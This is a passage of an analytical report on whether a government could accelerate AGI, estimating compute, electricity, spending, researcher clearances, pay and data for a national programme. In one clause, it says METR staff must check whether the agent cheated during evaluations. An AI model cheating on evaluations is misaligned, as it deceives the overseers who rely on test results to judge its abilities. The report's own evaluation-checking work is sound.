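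With that value, a programme that pooled four times as much training compute would double the time horizon, because the square root of four is two. The extra chips would also allow more experiments, and in this model the resulting algorithmic improvements would eventually raise the gain to about fourfold. At the old pace, a twofold to fourfold gain would take between seven and fourteen months, roughly in line with the year that Berg and Ho estimated using a different method.

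A state might gain more by sustaining the growth of compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if compute grew only as fast as OpenAI was forecasting in 2025, a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A government that made up the whole shortfall in compute would bring that date forward by about four years, if the formula holds.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the formula on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. The fit levelled off somewhat for the largest models, though less after they corrected for how efficiently the models' developers had used compute. They don't consider the result decisive.

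The formula also assumes that progress on algorithms is limited by a shortage of compute for experiments, not of researchers. If AI systems can do much of the research themselves, ability could grow faster than compute. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research, and The Indian Express quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This indicator has advanced a long way since 2020, but a government still couldn't use it to work out how much AGI would cost.

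### Capital intensity

A programme can buy twice as many chips, but hiring twice as many researchers doesn't reliably produce twice as many discoveries. Levin and Maas therefore think a runway is closer if progress depends more on equipment. They point out that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $12 million, less than the combined price of a full load of missiles for one F-35 fighter and its pilot's helmet.

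Private spending on AI data centres is now hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Evidence also suggests that computing power has begun to replace some of researchers' work. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

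This evidence comes from survey answers rather than real trades, and OpenAI sells the agents. Still, a state that couldn't hire another thousand top researchers could buy more agent time if it had the chips, so this indicator points more clearly to a runway than any of the others. It would be weaker evidence if progress came to depend on judgement that the agents lack. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the agents still struggle to plan experiments and produce reliable results.

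### Parallel approaches

A large project will meet unforeseen obstacles, and is more likely to overcome them if several methods look promising. Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that several dozen projects were pursuing AGI, but did not judge how many distinct approaches these represented.

The industry has since shown that it can change course when a new method works. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability clearly accelerated around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models heavily by reinforcement learning, so progress no longer depended only on predicting more text. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. If so, developers would need another way to maintain that pace.

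World models and the combined systems that Marcus favours might supply what current models lack, though neither has results comparable to those of the leading language models. Researchers have more approaches to try than they did when progress relied on text prediction alone, but they have yet to show that any of the alternatives would provide what is missing.

### Speed of feedback

Researchers can try more ideas if they learn quickly whether each one works. Slow physical tests limit a project's speed, whatever its budget. Levin and Maas did not judge whether this limit applied to AGI research in 2020.

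Feedback is now very fast in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately and reinforcement learning can use the result. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents have cut the time its researchers need to test experimental tools from several days to one. Other steps, such as large training runs, remain slow. METR says the roughly 1,000 attempts in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails and people have to check whether the agent cheated.

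Judgement is harder to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, covers some more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Fast feedback therefore suggests that progress can continue on work that software can check, but not that it can continue on everything AGI would have to do.

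### The behaviour of key actors

Levin and Maas suggest inferring some of what companies and governments privately know from how those organisations act. If scientists admitted they couldn't usefully spend a much larger budget, the surface area would probably be small. A laboratory that suddenly sought and attracted far more money may have found a way to use it. A government might reveal its view by making AI policy more nationalistic or putting unexplained funds into partnerships with companies.

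Their main evidence against a runway in 2020 has reversed. Laboratories that could not raise several billion dollars a year now have far more, and by the same reasoning this should count heavily in favour of a runway. But a company may buy chips because customers want its current products. One way to check is to count only the compute used for training and experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues found had grown exponentially at OpenAI since 2018. Demand for products can help pay for that growth, but it doesn't explain why the company chose to put so much into research.

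Ruling out a bubble is harder. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of continuing METR's trend, and that investors study METR's chart closely. If the chart prompts the spending, the spending adds little evidence beyond the chart, and treating the two as separate signs of a runway would count the same evidence twice.

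Private information still matters. Anthropic gave METR access to internal test scores and models the public had not seen, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing before the report was published. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR admits readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for the whole industry to slow down. He presumably believes that rapid progress is close, though a company can have other reasons to want its competitors to slow down.

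Government actions are weaker evidence that AGI has become an engineering problem. The American government has restricted access to some models, but no state is known to have begun a project of the size that Levin and Maas describe. Officials with secret information may see no runway to AGI, or governments may simply be slow to act.

### How a state could misjudge the runway

Levin and Maas set no thresholds or weights for their indicators, so an official could conclude that AGI has or hasn't become an engineering problem by choosing which indicators to emphasise. They accept that the criteria are vague, and argue that if anyone could make them fully precise, the distance to the runway would already be clear.

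There is much stronger evidence of a path to AI that automates software-based research than of a path to AGI. Developers pursuing the narrower goal can measure progress, test many ideas quickly and replace some scarce labour with compute. AGI would also need good judgement where feedback is slow and, under some definitions, manual skill. There is no agreed list of steps to either goal.

The indicators also can't show who would reach AGI first. Companies now spend so much that they may already be far along any path to AGI that exists. A state could be right that AGI had become an engineering problem and still have little to add.

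A government could also start too early, as the American defence research agency DARPA did with its Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s. Levin and Maas think rivalry makes this mistake more likely. Once officials believe their own country could reach AGI with a huge effort, they may assume a rival could too, and begin before they are confident in the science. Levin and Maas would still take the possibility of such attempts seriously even if nine in ten were premature, because the tenth might succeed. They want researchers to develop the indicators in public, because otherwise each government would have to guess in private what the others have seen.

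## How much computing power and electricity a state could add

If AGI has become an engineering problem, a government's most obvious contribution is more computing power than any company can gather alone. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that an American programme could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, using about 500 times as much compute as Grok 3's training and 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. They assumed the programme would have money and political support, and looked mainly at the physical limits.

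### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

Their first calculation starts from the budget. At Apollo's peak share of GDP, the programme would spend $244 billion a year for three years. Berg and Ho set aside a fifth of this for costs other than hardware. At 2025 prices, a dollar spent on H100s bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, which works out at roughly $45,000 per chip. They expected a dollar to buy 30% more each year, so the second year's money would go 1.3 times as far as the first year's, and the third year's 1.69 times as far:

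0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations a second

This equals the speed of about 17 million H100s. The programme would run them for 100 days at 40% of full speed. Berg and Ho then double the result, because chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

For the second calculation, Berg and Ho multiplied Nvidia's data-centre revenue by the American share of the world's AI computing power and wrote the chips off over four years. This gave about $99 billion of usable hardware in the United States in mid-2025. Projecting Nvidia's sales forward, they expected an average of about $230 billion of hardware a year, enough for 27 million H100 equivalents in total. They estimated that a 100-day run on these chips would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

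That result seems too high. With the assumptions of the first calculation, 27 million H100 equivalents would do 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. To reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the chips would have to run at 64% of full speed instead of 40%. The correction hardly affects the headline figure, which is close to the lower one.

The number of chips, however, now looks too low. Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's, although Google's chips made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, predicted 18 million for that date and 100 million by the end of 2027. Five American cloud companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power. If they kept that share, they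 would have about 70 million of the predicted 100 million H100 equivalents, more than twice as many as a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need.

Both of Berg and Ho's calculations put every chip into one run, which no company does. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments and only a minority to final training runs. If a programme divided the same 27 million chips in a similar way, its main run would get less than a quarter of them, or at most about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That would still be more than 100 times the computation used to train Grok 3.

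### Where the gain comes from

Berg and Ho think the programme would reach a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about two years earlier than the existing trend implies. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the developers who trained Grok 3 in early 2025 would reach that size around the middle of 2029.

The gain comes from concentrating chips rather than from extra money, since Berg and Ho expected private companies to spend as much anyway. Their estimate of a four- or fivefold increase from consolidation alone assumes that the largest project would devote the same share of its chips to its largest training run as companies do. With runs growing fourfold a year, that increase equals a little over a year of growth. The rest of the gain has to come from diverting chips from experiments and customers.

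Newer data suggest a slightly smaller benefit from pooling. Epoch AI's explorer covers five frontier developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Computing power in use (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's total, a gap equal to about 11 months of growth. The individual estimates are uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure, for example, could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

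A government could also take the chips that frontier developers don't use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is about 14 million H100 equivalents, eight times OpenAI's total and equal to about 18 months of growth. The government would have only five companies to negotiate with or compel. But it would have to shut down systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram, and cut off businesses that rent computing power. Some of the chips also had not yet been installed, and some were probably outside the United States.

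The benefit of pooling will shrink if the market concentrates computing power by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, grow a third faster than the total each year, and have about 80% after five years. If one company already had half the country's chips, pooling the rest could at most double its computing power. Companies are also renting chips from their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

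### How much electricity the run would need

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 GW. They start with an eight-chip H100 server, which draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. They add 10% for cooling and other overheads and assume chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. Finally, they multiply by 0.4, the utilisation rate from the training calculation.

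Applying the factor of 0.4 in this last step is probably a mistake. In the training calculation, utilisation means the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed that the run achieves. A chip working at 40% of that speed spends much of its time moving data or waiting for it, but still draws far more than 40% of its full power. The site also needs a supply large enough for its peak demand. Without the factor, the answer is 18.5 GW.

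Other figures support the higher estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's 15 million H100 equivalents needed more than 10 GW in January 2026. At that rate, 27 million would need more than 18 GW. OpenAI used 1.9 GW for its 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and at that rate 27 million would need 29 GW. More efficient chips will lower these figures, but even Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 implies about 17 GW.

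No existing site comes close to either figure. In September 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2, at about 0.946 gigawatts. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it, at about 1.037 gigawatts. The programme would need about seven times New Carlisle's capacity on Berg and Ho's figure, or about 18 times on the corrected one. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, and the five largest planned sites total 9.1 gigawatts. The ratios are rough because these capacities exclude cooling and about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

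The correction probably rules out a single location. Berg and Ho note that power companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also suggest enlarging a project already under way by requisitioning electricity from nearby plants. By their figures, expanding the site at Abilene, Texas, to 7.4 GW would take about 2% of the state's generating capacity, and expanding the one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, to the same size would take about 6% of that state's. For 18.5 GW, the shares would be about 10% and 29%. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI thought training on a local electricity network was unlikely to exceed 10 GW by 2030.

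A programme could link several sites instead. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a network of data centres across the United States could supply between 2 and 45 GW to one training run by 2030, and that the data connections between them would probably not be a major obstacle. The country has enough electricity, since 18.5 GW is about 4% of what American power stations produced on average in 2023. But 18.5 GW is also roughly the combined capacity of all 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in mid-2026, so linking existing sites would mean taking over nearly every large AI data centre for more than three months.

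The programme could also train for longer with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being worthwhile after about nine months, because by then a developer would do better to start again with newer chips and algorithms. Over nine months, about 10 million H100 equivalents drawing 7 GW could do as much computation as 27 million could in 100 days. But the run would have to begin around the start of April 2027 to finish by the end of that year, with the chips and power already in place.

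### What companies already spend

Private spending has grown so fast that an Apollo-sized budget no longer stands out. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks what the four largest spenders tell investors about their capital spending for the year:

| Company | Plan for 2026 as of January | Plan for 2026 as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
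| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The October total is about three times Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion. It covers spending worldwide, and not all of it is for AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. But International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that most of the four companies' spending goes to AI. They would match Berg and Ho's budget if a third of the total went to AI in the United States.

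Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a similar estimate from Bank of America, of up to $1.16 trillion for large cloud companies. A government that added $244 billion of its own would increase the total by about a quarter, but only if manufacturers could supply the extra chips. Otherwise the money would mostly raise prices and divert chips from companies.

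Private spending might not last, though. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they earned in the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one large AI infrastructure company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. A state's money would be most useful after such a cut, when it could keep construction going and take over unwanted orders. Meanwhile, companies have claimed much of the future supply. According to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*, five of them have committed more than $3 trillion to future leases and purchases, mostly connected with data centres.

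### Ten times the largest project

Levin and Maas set a threshold of 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which is much harder to reach than Apollo's share of GDP. When they wrote in 2020, the Manhattan Project's share of GDP was equivalent to about $80 billion a year, and Amazon alone now plans to spend nearly three times that. If one company's $200 billion counts as an existing project, ten times as much is $2 trillion a year. That is eight times Apollo's peak share and about 6.5% of a GDP of $30.5 trillion, the figure implied by Berg and Ho's calculations. A hundred times as much would be about two-thirds of GDP.

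This comparison understates the state's relative spending power, because a cloud company's $200 billion pays for much more than an attempt to build AGI. OpenAI is a closer match, and its president testified that it would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Ten times that is $500 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. If research still takes about half of OpenAI's computing power, ten times that share would cost about $250 billion, almost exactly the Apollo-sized budget. By that estimate, the United States could afford the low end of Levin and Maas's range.

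A state might not be able to buy enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. A project using ten times as much would have needed all of the world's supply, including the chips in China, and possibly more than existed. If it needed more, manufacturers would first have had to produce the extra chips.

The leading companies are also still growing. OpenAI forecasts that its data centres will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. BNT's *"Спейсекс" може да задмине "Гугъл" по мощности за AI за 18 месеца* reports that SpaceX is aiming for about 13 GW by the end of that year. If a leading company reached 12 GW, a state would need 120 GW for a tenfold lead, about twice what Dean expects all the world's AI data centres to need by then. Company targets often slip, but even if the company reached only 6 GW, a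 tenfold lead would be unrealistic, because it would take about 60 GW, roughly Dean's figure for the whole world. The pools available at the end of 2025, between three and a half and eight times OpenAI's computing power, fall short of Levin and Maas's standard.

### What a government could speed up

A government could speed up permits as well as pool chips. TechRadar's *SpaceX säger sig kunna bygga mer datorkapacitet än Google* reports that Colossus 2 has 89 gas turbines able to generate about 2.5 GW, but that environmental rules will eventually limit them to about 1.24 GW. SpaceX may temporarily run some extra turbines, provided it retires them by July 2027. A government could lift the limit and double the electricity the site is allowed to generate without buying new turbines, but people living nearby, who already object to the turbines, would have to put up with the pollution.

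A government could also decide who gets connected to the grid. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* describes how the utility AEP Ohio had to pause all new connections for data centres, which threatened Meta's Prometheus site. Meta responded by planning its own gas plant, first of 400 megawatts and then of 700. The think tank IFP considers on-site generation the most practical way to power 5-gigawatt clusters of chips. A national programme could also generate power on site, but unlike a company, it could order a utility to connect its site first or to divert electricity from other customers.

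Priority orders would let a programme get scarce equipment ahead of other buyers. Berg and Ho note that the Manhattan Project had a top-priority rating of this kind, and they would use the Defense Production Act for the same purpose. They estimate that generating capacity for a 7.4 GW site would cost about $8 billion. Even 18.5 GW would cost about $20 billion, less than a tenth of one year's budget, so the programme could afford to pay suppliers a large premium for faster delivery.

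A state could also keep spending after companies reached their limits. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if the industry more than doubles its annual capital spending. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual spending to $4 trillion in 2029, about 13% of American GDP. A wealthy government might pay for one such doubling, but probably not several.

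### What it could not hurry

Building a data centre takes much less time than building the power supply for it. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and xAI built Colossus 1 in just over four months. The most recent American power stations of more than 3 GW took about five years to build, a new transmission line takes about a decade, and the waiting list for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s. A priority order would move the programme to the front of that list, but manufacturers would have to expand their factories before they could deliver more turbines in total.

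Chips have a similar problem. Dean expects two stages of production to limit output until the end of 2027. One is advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory closely so that data can move between them very quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of it. The other is high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, which comes mainly from SK Hynix in South Korea. Dean thinks raw capacity at both stages could double each year, but he expects output to grow by only about 65% a year because each new generation of chips is harder to make. Better designs add another 35% a year, so total computing power would grow about 2.25 times a year.

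American priority orders could likewise change who gets these chips first, but not how many the Taiwanese and South Korean factories make. Berg and Ho also warn that a national programme might begin during a war, for example over Taiwan, in which case Nvidia would be less likely to be able to supply all the chips.

The main shortage can change within months, so a programme that solved only one might soon run into another. In August 2026, Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* reported that supplies of chips and memory were becoming the physical limits on SpaceX's expansion. By October, according to BNT, Elon Musk was saying that electricity, cooling and related equipment held the company back more than chips did. That month Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

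Some of the research also has to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho list the time needed for smaller test runs among the reasons their estimate may be too optimistic. A programme that started from the size of Grok 3's training run and increased it by no more than ten times at each step would need three runs to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If each lasted 100 days, they would take ten months, not counting time to study the results or fix faults. The real gap may be smaller, because companies have published little about the size of their training runs since early 2025 and may already have done larger ones. More chips would let the programme test several designs at each size, but it would still have to wait for the results before choosing what to train next.

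## Whether talent, data and know-how could be brought together

A programme that pooled the country's chips would still need people who know how to train a frontier model, data to train it on, and the unpublished methods that make training efficient. A few companies have most of these people, data and methods. Even if a government took over their data centres by order, it couldn't stop their researchers from resigning.

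### The size of the workforce

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the company's IPO prospectus. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, Fortune (2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*.

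Most of these people don't do frontier research. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's, and both companies also hire people to build products. No company says how many researchers it has. If a quarter of the roughly 12,000 people at the two companies do research, they have about 3,000 researchers, and those at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI might bring the total to between 5,000 and 6,000. Epoch AI warns that even the staff counts are sporadic and hard to verify, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

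Few people have managed a very large training run. Aschenbrenner expects only a few hundred researchers to move to the secure site he proposes. A programme could therefore be small by government standards, but it would depend heavily on people it could not replace.

### Foreign nationals

A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were born abroad and that many laboratory employees were Chinese nationals. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, an older study from Georgetown University, found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many of those researchers were senior academics, so the figure is only a rough guide to company staff. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes two more recent studies that found researchers born and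 educated in China have played major roles in the leading American laboratories for years.

Only American citizens can hold an ordinary security clearance, and no published figure shows how many foreign-born researchers have become citizens. If 60% of 5,000 researchers were born abroad and half of those had become citizens, the remaining 1,500 foreign-born researchers, or 30% of the workforce, could not get an ordinary clearance.

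Harris and Harris would get round this by greatly expanding Limited Access Authorizations, which let a non-citizen see specified classified material without a full clearance. They also think the Chinese government puts pressure on researchers, including some American citizens, through relatives in China. Excluding everyone with family in China would deprive the programme of some of its best people, but admitting them would require much closer monitoring.

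The supply of new researchers is also uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States was keeping the top Chinese-born AI researchers it already had, but that more of China's talented researchers appeared to be staying there from the start. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI* (2025) argues that the United States is losing ground to China in developing and attracting researchers while depending more on Chinese ones. It recommends a special visa for foreign AI researchers. A programme closed to foreigners would make both problems worse.

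### How long clearances take

Figures for clearance times differ because agencies measure different things. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for a Secret one, counting only the fastest 90% of industry applicants. ClearanceJobs' latest figures are 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret, but these are averages over all cases, so they don't prove that the process has slowed down. Of the 243 days, the initial paperwork takes 20, the investigation 97, and the decision to grant or deny the clearance 126. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives 205 days for Top Secret across the whole government.

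Pooling the chips of the five leading developers would be worth about 11 months of growth in training runs. If researchers could not work during an eight-month wait for clearances, the programme would lose most of that gain.

The programme probably wouldn't have to wait for full vetting before its researchers started work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80% of the people the American government vets start work on a preliminary decision, though this figure covers many ordinary jobs and relies on incomplete reports from agencies. Vetting 5,000 researchers would also add only about 3% to the more than 152,000 cases that the agency responsible for most investigations had pending in mid-2026, and a president who cared about the programme could have the researchers' cases handled first.

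An interim security clearance may not be enough. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the government could call in AI experts during a crisis, reports that interim clearances can save several months, but that some agencies restrict holders so tightly that they can do little useful work. Officials also differ in how they treat past drug use, which is common enough in Silicon Valley to disqualify or put off some applicants. The institute's best suggestion is to clear people before the government needs them, while they are still in their present jobs. This would help a national programme too, although clearing thousands of AI researchers would alert rivals that a project was planned.

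Researchers would also face security measures beyond the clearance itself. Harris and Harris describe those that would apply to a weapons project: detailed questions about relatives and travel, continuous monitoring of communications, and inspection of personal phones and laptops. They accept that these measures would slow research and annoy the researchers.

### Pay

Anthropic still has to record $23.7 billion of expense for share awards it has already made, over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread over 5,300 employees, that is about $2.1 million per person per year, before salary and stock options, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000. The $2.1 million is an accounting value, and the amounts differ widely between employees.

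The Institute for Law & AI thinks that keeping even a few hundred specialists on competitive pay would be too expensive for federal budgets and probably impossible under existing pay limits. The cost would be a problem for an ordinary agency, but not for a programme the size of Apollo. Paying 5,000 researchers $4 million each would cost $20 billion a year, about 8% of Berg and Ho's $244 billion budget. The main obstacle is the legal pay limits, which Congress could lift if it were willing to pay engineers ten times the president's salary.

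Employees' stock options create a further difficulty. According to International Business Times, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on paper on 30 June 2026, and holders could not yet exercise about $48 billion of that. Employees have a strong reason to stay until they can. A government that bought the company and paid everyone at once would remove that reason and make it easy for them to retire. It would do better to convert the options into cash payments spread over several years and made only to people who stayed.

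### Whether staff would stay

No government has taken over a frontier developer, so the evidence comes from smaller disputes. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to keep the same limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned the following month over the company's agreement with the department. In September, NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill everyone.

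The resignations and the letter show that some staff object to particular uses of AI strongly enough to act, and that high pay doesn't stop everyone from leaving. But two resignations are few, and signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job. A programme would probably lose more people if its first stated aim was weapons rather than science.

The clearest case of collective action came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board reinstated him within days. Staff had financial reasons to want him back, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A government could therefore lose a whole team in a week if it removed a company's leaders, but it might keep most of the staff if it kept the leaders and protected employees' shares.

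Researchers would have fewer other places to work if the programme controlled nearly all the chips. Harris and Harris also point out that many researchers regard their work as a calling, and suspect that many of the best would put up with surveillance and a remote site rather than be left out. This is plausible for people who believe superintelligence is close, but less so for those who have come to think nobody should build it and for foreign researchers with good offers at home.

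### A contractor-run laboratory

Some of these problems disappear if the researchers don't become civil servants. At national laboratories such as Los Alamos, the government owns the site and pays a contractor to run it. The scientists work for the contractor, so they are outside the federal pay scale. The Institute for Law & AI adds that contractors' staff are generally exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules that might force a federal employee to sell shares in an AI company.

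Contractors still face much the same clearance rules and waiting times as government employees. National laboratories employ many foreign scientists, mostly on unclassified work, but politicians and commentators are pressing them to employ fewer. The Washington Times (2026) reports on a letter that called the vetting of Chinese citizens at the Energy Department's laboratories insufficient. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *America's research labs are wide open to espionage* claims that tens of thousands of foreign nationals in the department's laboratory system have never had comprehensive screening. A new AGI laboratory would attract far more scrutiny than a materials laboratory does.

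Choosing a supplier under normal federal rules can also be slow, sometimes taking two years by the institute's account, although an agency with a suitable contract already in place can order work within weeks. The agency would still need its own experts, because contractors may not make decisions that belong to the government, and officials can't supervise research they don't understand. A contractor-run laboratory would therefore largely solve the pay problem but do little about the nationality problem.

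### Which data a state could add

Frontier models get most of their general knowledge from public text, and a state has little to add to it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens (short fragments) of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Every large developer has already collected much of the same text, so merging their collections would mostly produce duplicates.

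A state could help more with copyrighted text, such as books, newspapers and scientific journals. Companies have to license this text or risk being sued, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Under American law, copyright owners can claim compensation if the federal government, or a contractor acting with its authorisation, uses their work, but they can't stop the use. A national programme could therefore train on nearly everything in print and pay the owners later. The extra text would improve a model's knowledge of specialised subjects, but it probably wouldn't give the model a new kind of ability.

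Records of users' work are scarcer. When a programmer asks a model for a change, rejects the first attempt and corrects the second, the record shows how a real job goes wrong and how a person fixes it. Such records matter because AGI has to do people's work, and much of that work never appears in public text. Each company has only its own records, so a merger would combine material that competitors have never shared. But many business customers forbid their suppliers to train on their data. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* mentions data retention among the problems of Anthropic's Fable model during a weak third quarter, which suggests that customers care what happens to their data. They would presumably care more if it went to a government.

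A model's answers are another source of training data. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers breaking its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these probably include laboratories that train their models on Claude's responses. A merged programme could openly use each company's best model to train the others.

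Training tasks with checkable answers may now be the most important kind of data, because reinforcement learning depends on them. Companies keep their collections private, so a national programme would gain from pooling them. The government could also contribute simulation software from its laboratories, which could grade answers in physics and chemistry. Its employees who plan logistics, audit accounts and defend networks could write tasks based on their work. But companies can pay experts to write similar tasks, except those based on secret work.

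Governments alone hold some kinds of data, and these mostly help with special uses:

- Experimental results from national laboratories, which the Energy Department's Genesis Mission aims to open up to AI, could improve models of materials, fusion and nuclear weapons.
- Health records could help a model to predict disease or find side effects of drugs.
- Satellite images train systems that recognise ships, crops or missile sites.
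- Classified reports would make a model more useful to intelligence analysts.

None of these would obviously help a model plan a project or learn an unfamiliar job. Laboratory data comes closest because it records failed experiments that scientists never publish. A model that learned from them might become better at research in general, though nobody has shown this yet.

Training a model on classified documents would also force officials to restrict it to people with the right clearances, because it might repeat secrets. It would be sensible to train a general model without secrets, then give a separate copy the classified material, in which case the classified data would play no part in reaching AGI.

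### Unpublished methods

Some of what a laboratory knows is easy to pass on. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could sometimes let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developers published three fairly simple techniques that, by Harris and Harris's reading, together improved efficiency more than tenfold.

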